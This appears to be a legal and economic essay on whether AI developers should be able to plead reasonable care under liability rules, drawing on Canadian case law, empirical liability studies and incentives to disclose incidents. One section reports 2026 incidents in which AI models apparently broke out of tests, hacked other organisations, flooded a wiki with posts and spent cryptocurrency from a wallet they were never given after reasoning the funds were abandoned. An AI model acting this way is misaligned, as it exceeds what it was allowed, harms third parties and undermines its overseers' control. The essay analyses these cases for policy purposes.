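The ministry then told its officers to use the unsafe-vehicle charge when a whole assembly broke away. That charge carried a maximum fine of $20,000 and let owners defend themselves by proving that they had taken reasonable care. For a time, owners had this defence if the axle broke but not if the nuts came loose, although the danger to other drivers was much the same. Comparing the two kinds of accident might have shown whether the defence affected safety, but the published totals do not separate them.

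The legislature has since amended the section so that a "wheel assembly" counts as a wheel. This would probably cover wheels that come off with their hub, though a lawyer could still argue about a broken axle. The law also survived a constitutional challenge, as Truck News' *Appeal court upholds controversial wheel-off law* (2003) reported.

Lawyers for an AI developer would have far more definitions to dispute. Under the ARCH Act, a developer that could not plead reasonable care would have strong reason to contest whether a power grid disruption was "significant", or whether the model that caused it still counted as a version of the developer's own.

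### Trucks and frontier models

Ontario officials investigated about 750 wheel losses and found that failed fasteners had caused more than 80% of them. When Park asked why the province had stopped researching the subject, an official answered, "There isn't anything new to learn." Tens of thousands of companies run trucks in Ontario, and they can all follow the same instructions for fitting a wheel. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, are few and have little experience of catastrophes to learn from, and nobody has a complete list of precautions that would prevent one.

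In Shavell's model, removing the defence does most good where courts cannot recognise the best precautions. Judges can easily learn how a truck wheel should be fitted, so the model gives little reason to expect Ontario's wheel law to increase care. Even perfect statistics from Ontario's highways would therefore be a poor guide to how AI developers would behave without the defence.

Routine chatbot failures, such as breaches of Bill C-34's crisis rule, are a closer match. A service with millions of users almost certainly has many conversations about suicide, so a regulator could count failures before and after changing the penalty. It would need to fix the reporting rules first, which Ontario did not do.

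### Strict liability for toxic spills

After Congress passed the Superfund law on hazardous waste in 1980, many American states wrote their own versions. Some made polluters pay for cleanup however careful they had been, while others required proof of negligence. States also changed their rules at different times. The economists Anna Alberini and David Austin used these differences to study accidental releases of toxic chemicals, most fully in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002). Their comparison matters most here because it is between a rule that allows care as a defence and one that does not.

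Strict liability in the American sense did not reduce spills in all cases. Its effect seemed to depend partly on company size, and small firms played a larger part in spills where liability did not depend on care. One explanation is that large companies left their riskiest work to small ones with little to lose, which would fit Shavell's bankruptcy result.

The results are hard to interpret because states did not choose their rules at random. A state with a serious spill problem has more reason to adopt a strict rule, so the rule can appear to cause the spills that prompted it. Alberini and Austin tried to correct for this statistically, but their correction depends on assumptions about why states chose their rules.

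Chemical spills are common, they can happen at thousands of plants, and engineers know a good deal about how to store a solvent safely. Frontier AI lacks all three features. The finding about small firms is easier to apply to AI because that finding depends on what a company can pay rather than on chemistry.

Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins had found signs of the same behaviour in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They studied diseases such as cancer that may appear decades after a worker's exposure, by which time a small employer may have closed. As American courts expanded liability, they compared industries where workers faced more of these hazards with those where workers faced fewer. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

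The study compares more and less exposure to liability, so it does not isolate the effect of removing the defence. A company facing large negligence claims would have a similar reason to hand dangerous work to a small contractor. Other economic changes also encouraged small firms in those years, and the study could only partly control for them.

A frontier developer would find it harder to hand training to a small contractor, because training takes more computing power than such a firm could afford. But the developer could license its riskiest model to a start-up with few assets and let the start-up release it to the public. The ARCH Act's joint liability would largely defeat this plan.

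### When more of the company's money is at stake

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2021) examines how companies behave when less of their money is at risk. In 1998 the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up after a subsidiary. The ruling gave parents new protection in parts of the country where federal appeals courts had held them responsible more readily, and changed little elsewhere. The paper compares toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants in the two sets of regions, before and after the ruling.

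Emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parent companies had gained protection. The plants were investing less in equipment to reduce pollution, and they did not seem to be producing more. This is good evidence that companies spend less on safety when they can lose less, and it is much more convincing than a before-and-after count such as Ontario's because it compares regions.

The study leaves the question of the defence open, however, because cleanup liability under the federal law did not depend on carelessness either before or after the ruling. The ruling changed whose money the government could reach. For AI, the study bears on developers that belong to a larger group, as Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. A liability rule that stopped at the subsidiary might have little effect if the subsidiary held few assets. Emissions also differ from catastrophes in that a plant releases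 them all year, so its managers can measure them and see what a filter achieves, whereas a developer may never learn whether a safeguard prevented a disaster.

Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studies a change in the other direction. Oil and gas producers in Texas must plug their wells and clean up pollution, but a small producer could go bankrupt and leave the bill to the state. In the early 2000s Texas began to require producers to post a bond, a financial company's guarantee that money would be available for this work. Bond sellers charge more to producers they consider risky, or turn them away.

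About 6% of producers left the industry soon after they became subject to the requirement, and those that left tended to be small and to have poor environmental records. Among the small firms, production fell and environmental performance improved substantially. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Texas had only ensured that someone would pay, without changing the defences a producer could plead.

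This is the most useful of these studies for a legislature because it tests a measure that one could copy. It supports both Canada's financial requirements for oil companies and Trout's case for compulsory insurance. A billion-dollar bond would change little for the largest AI developers but would matter more for a small company that modified a powerful open model, much as the Texas rule mattered most for the smallest drillers. However, a bond seller can look up how often wells leak, while an insurer has no comparable record for frontier models and so might refuse cover to a careful newcomer as readily as to a reckless one.

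### Liability and new inventions

Trout and Ramakrishnan worry that heavy liability would deprive the public of useful products. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have tested whether this happens in medicine, and their results are mixed.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) examined American states that had limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, for example by capping damages for pain and suffering. Patents for medical devices fell by about 14% after these reforms, when they should have risen if liability had been holding back invention. Doctors who risk large claims want equipment that makes mistakes less likely, and manufacturers seem to have invented less of it once the risk shrank. The effect was strongest in the fields of medicine where patients sue most often.

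Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found the opposite for implants. Around 1990 a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt after its products failed, and patients sued the large chemical companies that had supplied the material, though each implant contained only a few cents' worth of it. Suppliers began refusing to sell to makers of permanent implants, and patenting of implants fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices. The suppliers had plenty of other customers, and their own patenting did not change noticeably.

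Both studies compare more liability with less, but neither tests the reasonable-care defence, and patents are an imperfect measure of useful invention. The implant case is still the best real example of what Ramakrishnan fears. A developer that supplies a model cheaply to a maker of hospital equipment is in much the same position as those chemical companies, and might respond by barring medical uses in its contracts. A developer that earns most of its revenue from a chatbot cannot leave its market so easily, so it has more reason to invent something safer, as the device manufacturers did when doctors feared lawsuits.

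## Would developers investigate and disclose less?

A developer can fix only the dangers it knows about, and hardly anyone outside a few companies can study frontier models closely. Ramakrishnan fears lawsuits give those companies a reason not to look for dangers or publish what they find. He raises this objection to every form of liability, including the negligence rule he prefers, but thinks removing the defence of reasonable care could well make the problem worse.

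### How a safety test becomes evidence

Suppose a developer's researchers test an unreleased agent and find that it breaks into other people's computers in 3 of 1,000 trials. They report this in a memo, which an executive reads, but the developer releases the agent anyway. A hospital later suffers an intrusion, and its lawyers can demand the memo before trial. They can use it to help show that the agent caused the intrusion, because the agent did the same thing in testing, and as evidence that the developer was careless. Because an executive knew of the risk, the memo may also support punitive damages on top of compensation. If nobody had run the test, the hospital would not have this evidence.

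The memo could instead help the developer if the executive had delayed the release and paid for a fix. But the researchers have to decide whether to run the test before they know what it will show or how their managers will respond.

Ramakrishnan accepts that market pressure would discourage some of this research even without lawsuits, because bad results frighten customers. Regulators in other industries can counter that pressure, as when the US Environmental Protection Agency uses its legal power to make chemical companies test their products and report the results. He writes that AI has no comparable regime. That is still broadly true, although the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include incident reporting. His argument draws mainly on writing about toxic substances, and he doesn't measure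 how much lawsuits have changed what AI developers study.

### What changes when care is no defence

Developers benefit most from ignorance under a recklessness test. The claimant must prove that someone senior knew of the danger, so a warning that nobody wrote down cannot be used against the company.

Under negligence, a record that a developer knew of a risk and did not address it can prove fault. Ignorance offers only partial protection, because a court also asks what the developer should have known, and skipping a standard test may itself be careless. A developer therefore has good reason to run the tests that its competitors run. It has much less reason to invent a new test, since no court would blame it for not doing so and the results might be used against it.

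A due-diligence defence makes records more valuable, because a developer that cannot document its care will lose. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability. The paper also describes how Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster kept up formal compliance while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". An AI developer could likewise write up in detail the tests it expected to pass but discuss its worst suspicions only in person, so the judge would see extensive records that left those suspicions out.

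If care is no defence, the hospital does not have to prove fault, so it does not need the memo about the agent for that. Engineers might then write more freely. Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve part of the problem at most. Punitive damages would still depend on how badly the company had behaved, and juries tend to award more for pain and suffering when they are angry with the defendant. A legislature could abolish both kinds of damages, but he thinks developers would then pay too little to make them careful.

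Ramakrishnan's more important point is that when care is no defence, proof that the model caused the harm is nearly all the claimant needs, so the developer has more to lose by creating that proof. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, the victims may never find out which model the criminal used. The developer therefore has a legal reason to choose the more dangerous release. Under negligence, it also has to worry that a jury will find that choice careless, but Ramakrishnan says nothing offsets the incentive when care is no defence.

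Ramakrishnan's conclusion goes slightly too far, because a more dangerous release also causes more accidents, and the developer will have to pay for some of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that hosting the model leads to $100 million of expected harm and victims can trace 80% of it to the developer, while publishing the weights leads to $200 million and victims can trace 10%. Without the defence, the developer expects to pay $80 million in damages if it hosts the model and $20 million if it publishes the weights, so it publishes. With the defence, if a court would accept hosting as careful and condemn publishing as careless, hosting costs nothing and publishing still costs $20 million, so the developer hosts. If victims could trace half of the harm from published weights, publishing would cost $100 million without the defence, and the developer would host under either rule. The conclusion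 therefore holds only where publishing makes harm much harder to trace, as it often will with open models.

He does not weigh Shavell's point that removing the defence can give a developer a reason to fund research that no court would have required. The developer might well do more research on future dangers and still tell the public less, because it gains nothing by helping victims of past accidents identify it.

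Trials would probably also reveal less, because claimants would no longer have to examine a company's testing and internal arguments to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that such investigations in private lawsuits have helped to start car recalls. He doubts that much of this investigation would disappear, because claimants would still look for misconduct in the hope of punitive damages. He also objects to making an injured person with a good case pay for an investigation that mainly benefits everyone else.

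He concludes that the incentive to stay ignorant is worse in one respect under negligence and in another without the defence, and he doubts that switching rules would solve it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems in three incidents, and on 9 September it added a fourth, which had happened in January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly connected the models to the internet, while the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

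OpenAI was slower to disclose another episode. On 4 September, outside researchers revealed that its agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company then acknowledged it had not made the episode public. OpenAI said it had regarded the posts as similar to misbehaviour it had already described, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

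On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which is voluntary. Forlini (2026) noted in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI remains free to keep other cases secret. By mid-October its list had grown to 19, including the Medicare breach, and most of the incidents dated from May or June. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had not known about three of the latest four until August or September. In one of them, a model questioned whether it had permission to use a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and made a payment from it.

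The new state laws do not seem to have required any of this. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if someone was killed or injured. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded even the Hugging Face hack fell below this threshold. Anthropic's four intrusions probably fell outside SB 53 for the same reason. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

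Some of what the companies published would be more damaging to them under negligence than under absolute liability. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its incidents partly on a failure of operational security and partly on two tendencies in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It mentioned that it had described both tendencies in earlier reports. A claimant's lawyer would quote that passage to show that Anthropic knew about them before it ran the models without safeguards. If care were no defence, the admission would matter only for punitive damages.

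The cryptocurrency payment is different because the hard part for the wallet's owner would have been finding out who spent the money. A company that publishes such an incident gives the victim the missing evidence, and it has the most to lose from publishing when that evidence is enough to win the case.

Suppose an agent has caused $40 million of damage, and the victims have a 10% chance of tracing it if the developer says nothing. Without a reasonable-care defence, disclosure costs the developer $40 million and silence costs $4 million on average, a saving of $36 million. With the defence, a careful developer that has a 70% chance of proving its care would pay $12 million on average if it disclosed. Silence would still cost $4 million if no jury would believe that a company that hid the damage had been careful, so the saving falls to $8 million. A careless developer with a 10% chance of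 winning would still save $32 million by keeping quiet. The defence therefore reduces the financial incentive to stay silent much more for careful developers than for careless ones.

The disclosures show that companies facing ordinary negligence law will sometimes voluntarily publish embarrassing facts, but they are weak evidence of what a developer would do after a serious accident. Most of the incidents caused little measurable loss, and Ramakrishnan, citing a California case, notes that tort law may offer nothing to a database owner whose only loss is the cost of investigating an intrusion. So publishing the incidents probably added little to either company's legal bills. Nobody outside the companies knows what they chose not to disclose.

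### Compulsory reporting

A duty to report takes away the developer's choice about whether to disclose, and some of the pressure for such a duty now comes from the industry. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The next month Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

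A duty to report only known incidents could make developers less willing to look for them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth intrusion. It later scanned roughly 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A law that required only prompt reporting would have treated a company that stopped after the first search, or never searched, more leniently than one that kept searching. To avoid this, the duty would have to require a minimum amount of searching.

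Compulsory reports are also awkward to combine with absolute liability offences. In *R. v. Fitzpatrick* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada let prosecutors use a fishing captain's compulsory catch records to prove that he had exceeded his quota. An AI developer in the same position would be supplying all the evidence needed to convict it. If it could plead due diligence, its report would still prove the prohibited act, but it could argue at trial that it had taken reasonable care. Ontario's truck operators faced a milder version of this problem when they voluntarily reported lost wheels.

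The penalty for hiding an incident therefore has to exceed what the developer saves by hiding it. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small in the $40 million example. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer has wrongfully injured someone and failed to discover and disclose the incident. Without the defence, damages for hidden harm would have to reach $400 million for a 10% chance of paying them to cost as much as disclosure. Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages for developers that did not hire independent investigators, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe. He doubts that any of these changes would be enough.

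### Protection for honest reports

Legislatures can also encourage disclosure by protecting those who report from some penalties. American pilots who report an accidental breach of the flying rules to NASA within ten days usually escape a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the breach was a crime or led to an accident. The protection doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing. Something similar could work for AI near misses, and companies have already shown some willingness to report in confidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two cases that developers shared anonymously, alongside 24 from public sources.

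The US Federal Rules of Evidence already prevent a claimant from using a company's later repair to prove that it had been careless. For example, OpenAI has said that it now blocks models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and a claimant could not normally use that change to prove that OpenAI should have made it sooner. Most courts do not extend the rule to the investigation behind a repair, so a claimant can still use the engineers' explanation of what went wrong. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but a claimant could still demand the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

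The objection is that a company could put its most damaging facts into a protected report and then refuse to give them to anyone it had injured. A Florida hospital tried this in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), withholding records of medical errors from a patient's family on the ground that it had filed them in a reporting system protected by federal law. Florida's Supreme Court ruled against the hospital because state law gave patients a right to such records. After a worker died at an Alberta oil sands site in 2014, Suncor claimed legal privilege over the records of its internal investigation. The province's Court of Appeal held in 2017 that the company had to justify the claim for each document.

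A narrower protection would cover the engineers' analysis but not the facts. Claimants could still obtain the logs and test results and question the people involved, and a developer that reported late or left something out would lose the protection. The cost to victims depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the analysis may be their best proof of carelessness, so protecting it could lose them the case. If care is no defence, they mainly need to know that the model harmed them, and a law could require the developer to tell them that much while keeping the analysis out of court. This is a real point in favour of removing the defence from compensation claims, and it answers part of Ramakrishnan's objection. (SB 3444 in Illinois would have gone far beyond protecting a report, by protecting the developer that published one from liability itself.)

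### Outside testing

Outsiders have already found things that developers missed or kept quiet about. Researchers exposed the wiki posts. The British government's AI Security Institute published its own account of unauthorised actions by a Claude model it was testing. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

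Such testers depend on the companies they examine. Ramakrishnan points out that many of them used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and that they need the developers' permission to use unreleased models. Testers who published too much could lose that access. If the law gave independent examiners the power to inspect, as he proposes, and also required them to report serious findings to a regulator, developers would gain less from staying silent under any liability rule. The examiners would need access to training and testing records as well as the finished model, because Anthropic found its intrusions in those records.

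## Is it fair and constitutional to penalise a careful developer?

If reasonable care is no defence, courts will sometimes convict a developer that did nothing wrong. Canada's constitution allows this when the only penalty is a fine, but not when someone could go to prison. It places far fewer limits on a law that makes the same developer compensate its victims, and the moral case for such a law is also stronger.

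### Prison

British Columbia made driving with a suspended licence an absolute liability offence with a minimum prison sentence, so even a driver who had no idea of the suspension would have gone to jail. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference Re Section 94(2) of the Motor Vehicle Act (B.C.)* (1985), usually called the Motor Vehicle Reference, all seven judges held that this breached section 7 of the Charter, which allows the state to deprive people of life, liberty or security of the person only in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice".

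Justice Antonio Lamer, who wrote the main judgment, held that this phrase limits what a law can punish as well as guaranteeing a fair procedure. A law that could convict someone "who has not really done anything wrong" (quoted in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Section 94 BC Vehicle Act Reference*) offends those principles, and it breaches section 7 if it can also take away the person's liberty. Dickson, by then Chief Justice, agreed.

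The court declined to hold that absolute liability by itself breaches section 7. Section 1 of the Charter lets governments justify reasonable limits on rights, but Lamer thought administrative convenience could justify jailing blameless people only in exceptional conditions such as war or an epidemic. An AI catastrophe might create such conditions, but a permanent statute passed in ordinary times could hardly rely on them. A legislature could still override section 7 for five years at a time by invoking the Charter's "notwithstanding" clause.

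A company cannot go to prison, and the Supreme Court held in *Irwin Toy* (1989) that section 7 protects only human beings. But a company charged under a law that also applies to people can challenge the law by showing that it would violate their rights. A legislature that wanted absolute liability for AI developers would therefore be safest if it applied the offence only to companies or ruled out prison for everyone. The second option would still let it fine executives. To make prison a possible penalty for them, it would have to at least let them prove due diligence.

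Careless drafting could lead a court to restore the reasonable-care defence. Ordinary speeding is an absolute liability offence in Ontario, but in 2007 the province also made driving 50 km/h over the limit a form of "stunt driving", with a possible jail term. Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld that offence in 2010 by interpreting it as one of strict liability, which in Canada allows a defence of reasonable care. Hastie, in *R. v. Raham*, calls the interpretation implausible. A court would probably interpret an AI statute the same way if it allowed executives to be imprisoned and did not mention care.

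### Who has to prove care

Section 11(d) of the Charter requires courts to presume that anyone charged with an offence is innocent. This presumption is hard to reconcile with Dickson's middle category, in which a judge who cannot decide whether the accused was careful must convict.

In 1990 Ontario's Court of Appeal struck down a rule that made the accused prove it had taken every reasonable precaution, holding that the rule was incompatible with the presumption of innocence. Prosecutors had charged the general contractor, Ellis Don, after a worker stepped onto a temporary wooden structure in an elevator shaft and fell thirteen floors to his death. Under the alternative, the accused would only have to raise a reasonable doubt about whether it had been careless, and the prosecution would then have to dispel that doubt. Kehoe (1991), in *Ellis Don and Strict Liability for Provincial Offences*,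 objected that the judges had applied criminal law principles mechanically to workplace safety, and warned that companies might become less vigilant.

In *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group Inc. and Chedore* (1991), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by five votes to four, a reversed burden of proof that required the accused to show it had taken reasonable care. Wholesale Travel had advertised holidays at "wholesale prices" while allegedly charging customers more than it paid for them, and the maximum penalty was five years in prison. Two of the five judges in the majority saw no breach of the presumption of innocence, partly because people who choose to enter a regulated business accept its conditions. The other three thought there was a breach but that the government had justified it, since prosecutors could rarely prove carelessness when the accused controlled the evidence.

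The ruling matters a great deal for AI. If a developer only had to raise a doubt about whether it was careless, evidence that it tested a model for six weeks and hired two outside teams would usually be enough. The prosecution would then have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the testing was inadequate, on a subject where most of the experts work for developers. That would give legislatures good reason to stop requiring fault and use absolute liability with fines. As long as the accused has to prove its care, the difficulty of getting at a company's records is a much weaker argument for removing the defence.

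*Wholesale Travel* was decided by a majority of one, which could change. Libman, an Ontario judge writing about twenty years after the decision, suggested moving strict liability offences punishable by imprisonment into a separate category of aggravated strict liability. This would help protect the other strict liability offences if the court ever reconsidered the decision.

The judges unanimously struck down another part of the advertising law. That part allowed the defence only to advertisers that also published a prompt correction, so someone who had taken every care beforehand but failed to correct the error could have gone to prison. A legislature might similarly want to allow AI developers a due diligence defence only if they reported an incident on time. It could set that condition if the penalty was a fine, but if prison was possible, it would have to punish late reporting as a separate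 offence.

### The truckers' challenge

Ontario's wheel law carries a fine of up to $50,000 and no prison term, so the trucking companies that challenged it, Transport Robert and William Cameron Trucking, could not argue that it threatened anyone's liberty. They relied instead on security of the person, which can include protection from serious psychological harm. They argued that a conviction labelled the owner as someone who had exposed innocent motorists to injury or death, and that the law gave a careful owner no chance to rebut that.

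The argument worked at first. Borkowski, in *Case open*, describes a judge who held that such a heavy fine increased the stigma of the offence, and that section 7 therefore required a due-diligence defence. The judge also found a breach of the presumption of innocence. Another judge, in Thunder Bay, rejected the section 7 argument, and the Court of Appeal had to settle the conflict.

In November 2003 the court unanimously upheld the law. According to Truck News, the court said that a wheel-loss conviction does not carry the intense stigma of a crime. It added that the right to security of the person does not protect people in a highly regulated, profit-making business from the "ordinary stress and anxieties" that regulation causes. The court also regarded the offence as a suitable way to reduce wheel losses.

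The docket for the Supreme Court of Canada's *Transport Robert (1973) Ltée v. Her Majesty the Queen* (2004) records that the Ontario Court of Appeal set aside an order for a new trial and entered a conviction. Transport Robert asked the Supreme Court for leave to appeal and for permission to introduce new evidence. The court refused both requests on 22 April 2004. Refusing leave does not endorse the lower court's decision, so the Court of Appeal's ruling binds Ontario's lower courts but not those of other provinces.

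The court's reasoning would apply easily to a developer fined because its chatbot failed to interrupt a conversation about suicide. It is less convincing for an executive convicted of causing a pandemic that killed 300 people, even if the only penalty was a fine, because few people would call the resulting disgrace ordinary stress. The court's view of stigma also depends on the public knowing that a conviction doesn't show whether the defendant took care, but the truckers complained that the public would assume a convicted defendant had been careless.

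### When an administrative penalty becomes punishment

Most Canadian penalties that exclude a reasonable-care defence are administrative, so they involve neither a conviction nor a criminal court. The complaint about the agricultural scheme came in *Doyon v. Canada* (2009), but the Federal Court of Appeal did not strike the scheme down. It told decision-makers to examine every element of a violation, and causation, carefully and to rely on facts instead of conjecture. On this approach, a regulator that penalised an AI developer regardless of care would need solid evidence that the model had caused the harm.

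Some tribunals have gone further and considered a defence of reasonable care where the statute allows it. OHS Insider's *Does Due Diligence Apply to Administrative Monetary Penalties for Environmental Violations?* describes a Quebec company that was penalised after dust from its site drifted into a residential area. The law did not exclude such a defence, so in 2015 the province's administrative tribunal considered what a reasonable, prudent and diligent person would have done, but it still ruled against the company.

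If the statute clearly excludes the defence, a developer could argue that the penalty is really a criminal punishment. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Guindon v. Minister of National Revenue* (2015). Tax officials had imposed a penalty of more than half a million dollars on Julie Guindon, a lawyer, for her part in a scheme that issued false receipts for charitable donations. She argued that section 11 of the Charter entitled her to the rights of a person charged with an offence, including the presumption of innocence.

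Those rights apply if the proceeding is criminal in nature or can lead to a "true penal consequence", meaning prison or a penalty that is punitive in purpose or effect. Size alone does not make a penalty punitive, but a sum out of proportion to what the regulation needs suggests punishment, as York University's *SCC Denies Charter Protection to Tax Adviser* (2015) explains. Courts also look at who receives the money, whether regulatory needs or sentencing principles determine the amount, and whether the penalty carries a stigma. The majority found that Guindon's penalty was not punitive. It reasoned that a large penalty may be necessary to stop people from treating it as a cost of doing business, as JD Supra's *Supreme Court Affirms Constitutionality of Administrative Monetary Penalty* notes.

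The penalty in Guindon required culpable conduct. But Administrative Law Matters' *It's Just (a) Fine* quotes the court's observation that the state imposes some regulatory penalties without considering anyone's state of mind, so a penalty does not become criminal just because fault is irrelevant to it.

### Three per cent of global revenue

A recent case involved a penalty on the scale that an AI developer might face. Canada's competition commissioner accuses Google of abusing its dominance in online advertising. The maximum penalty is three times the benefit Google gained or, if nobody can reasonably work that out, 3% of its annual worldwide revenue, the same percentage that Bill C-34 uses. Google added up 3% of its revenue for each year from 2008 to 2024 and told the Competition Tribunal it could owe $91 billion.

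Justice Andrew Little dismissed the challenge in March 2026. PPC Land's *Canada's $91B Google ad tech case clears its biggest legal hurdle yet* (2026) reports that he called the figure "hypothetical at best", because the tribunal had not yet found any wrongdoing by Google. Under the statute, the penalty's purpose is not to punish, and the tribunal must weigh matters such as the effect on competition and the company's finances. Little accepted that a penalty of billions could damage Google's reputation but distinguished this from the stigma of a criminal conviction.

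*Eye-Watering (but not Unconstitutional) Penalties* (2026), by the large law firm McCarthy Tétrault, calls the tribunal's reasoning on the penalty's size circular: the penalty would be unconstitutional only if the tribunal set it too high, and the tribunal can avoid that by choosing a lower figure. It adds that a stated aim of deterring a company does not by itself remove the stigma of a huge penalty. Both criticisms are fair, but the first does little to help Google, since a power to choose a lawful amount is not unlawful just because someone might misuse it. Google appealed (The Wire Report, 2026, *Google appeals dismissal of Charter challenge in ad market monopoly case*). In June the tribunal ordered it to pay about $358,000 of the commissioner's costs (Deschamps, 2026, *Competition Tribunal orders Google to pay more than $358,000 in watchdog's costs*).

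Suppose a Canadian statute let a regulator impose a penalty of up to 3% of a developer's global revenue whenever its chatbot encouraged a suicide, and allowed no defence of reasonable care. For a hypothetical developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum penalty would be $1.5 billion.

Without a reasonable-care defence, that amount would be harder to justify. A careless company may need a large penalty to change its ways, but a company that already takes every reasonable precaution has less to change. The regulator could cite Shavell's argument that the threat might lead the developer to fund new safeguards or release fewer models. But that argument is theoretical, and Little declined to settle a dispute between two economists about whether the competition penalty deterred too much, because he found their evidence too abstract.

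Ignoring care helps the regulator in other respects. Criminal sentences depend heavily on blame, so a penalty that disregards blame looks less like a criminal sentence. A finding should also carry less stigma if the public understands that it doesn't imply carelessness. The money would presumably go to the government, but Little did not give that factor much weight.

The outcome would probably depend on how the statute set the penalty. If the regulator had to consider the developer's precautions and what would secure future compliance, a careful developer should pay far less than the maximum, and courts would probably uphold the scheme. A fixed 3% for every violation would rule out such adjustments, and a court could more easily find it disproportionate to any regulatory need.

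Even if the developer persuaded a court that the penalty was punitive, it could not use reasonable care as a defence. Section 11 would entitle it only to an independent tribunal and to proof of the violation beyond a reasonable doubt. Ontario's truckers already had those protections because they were charged in court, and the absolute liability offence was still upheld. A company also cannot argue that a penalty is cruel and unusual, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that only human beings have this protection. The constitution therefore leaves it mostly to legislators to decide whether fining a careful company is fair.

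### Condemning a company and making it pay

In 1965 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses condemnation. On this view, convicting a developer that took every reasonable precaution is unfair even if the fine is small, because the conviction condemns the developer for something it could not reasonably have avoided.

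A court can order compensation without blaming anyone. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a Minnesota case, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves damaged the dock by throwing the ship against it. The court thought the crew had acted prudently, since leaving would have been dangerous, but it still made the shipowner pay for the damage because the shipowner had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense. Weil makes a similar argument about developers that profit from a risk while bystanders bear it.

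Compensation also shifts a loss that has already happened. If a model causes $10 million of damage that no reasonable care could have prevented, either the developer or the victims must bear it, and neither is to blame. A fine adds a second loss and leaves the victims no better off.

Defenders of absolute liability offences can reply that a company has no feelings to hurt and chose to enter a dangerous business for profit. Its shareholders would bear the fine just as they would bear compensation. This is a good answer to the claim that a fine is cruel, and it supports making the company bear costs, but it does not show that the company deserves condemnation. That matters in practice because a conviction tells customers and investors less about a developer if courts convict the careful and the careless alike. Careless developers then lose less from being convicted.

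The objection is weakest for small administrative penalties, which work more like Feinberg's parking tickets. A $25,000 penalty for a late report carries little condemnation, but it would be hard to say the same of a $1.5 billion penalty, whatever purpose the statute declared.

Some compensation rules are unfair too. The ARCH Act could make a developer pay for a disaster caused by a rival that had copied its model without permission, and the developer's profit from the original model does not justify that. Punitive damages are a problem because, although they go to the victim, they are meant to punish. In *Whiten v. Pilot Insurance* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada reserved them for conduct, such as malice, that departs markedly from ordinary standards of decency. Weil's plan to award them after near misses would therefore need legislation in Canada. If courts then awarded them against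 careful developers, Dickson's objection to punishing the innocent would fully apply.

### Which government could create a civil rule

The Charter would do little to restrict a law that made developers compensate victims regardless of how careful the developers had been. Section 11 does not apply to ordinary lawsuits, and section 7 does not protect companies. The harder constitutional question is whether Parliament or the provinces could pass the law.

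The Constitution Act, 1867 gives the provinces power over "property and civil rights", which here means private rights such as contracts, ownership and compensation for injury. A province could enact a rule for AI on its own, as Ontario did for dog bites. The law could be valid even though the developer would usually be in another country. British Columbia gave itself a right to sue tobacco companies, many of them based elsewhere, for the cost of treating smokers. The Supreme Court upheld that statute in *British Columbia v. Imperial Tobacco* (2005) because it was mainly about costs that arose within the province. A law about people injured in British Columbia by a model trained in California would have a similar connection to the province.

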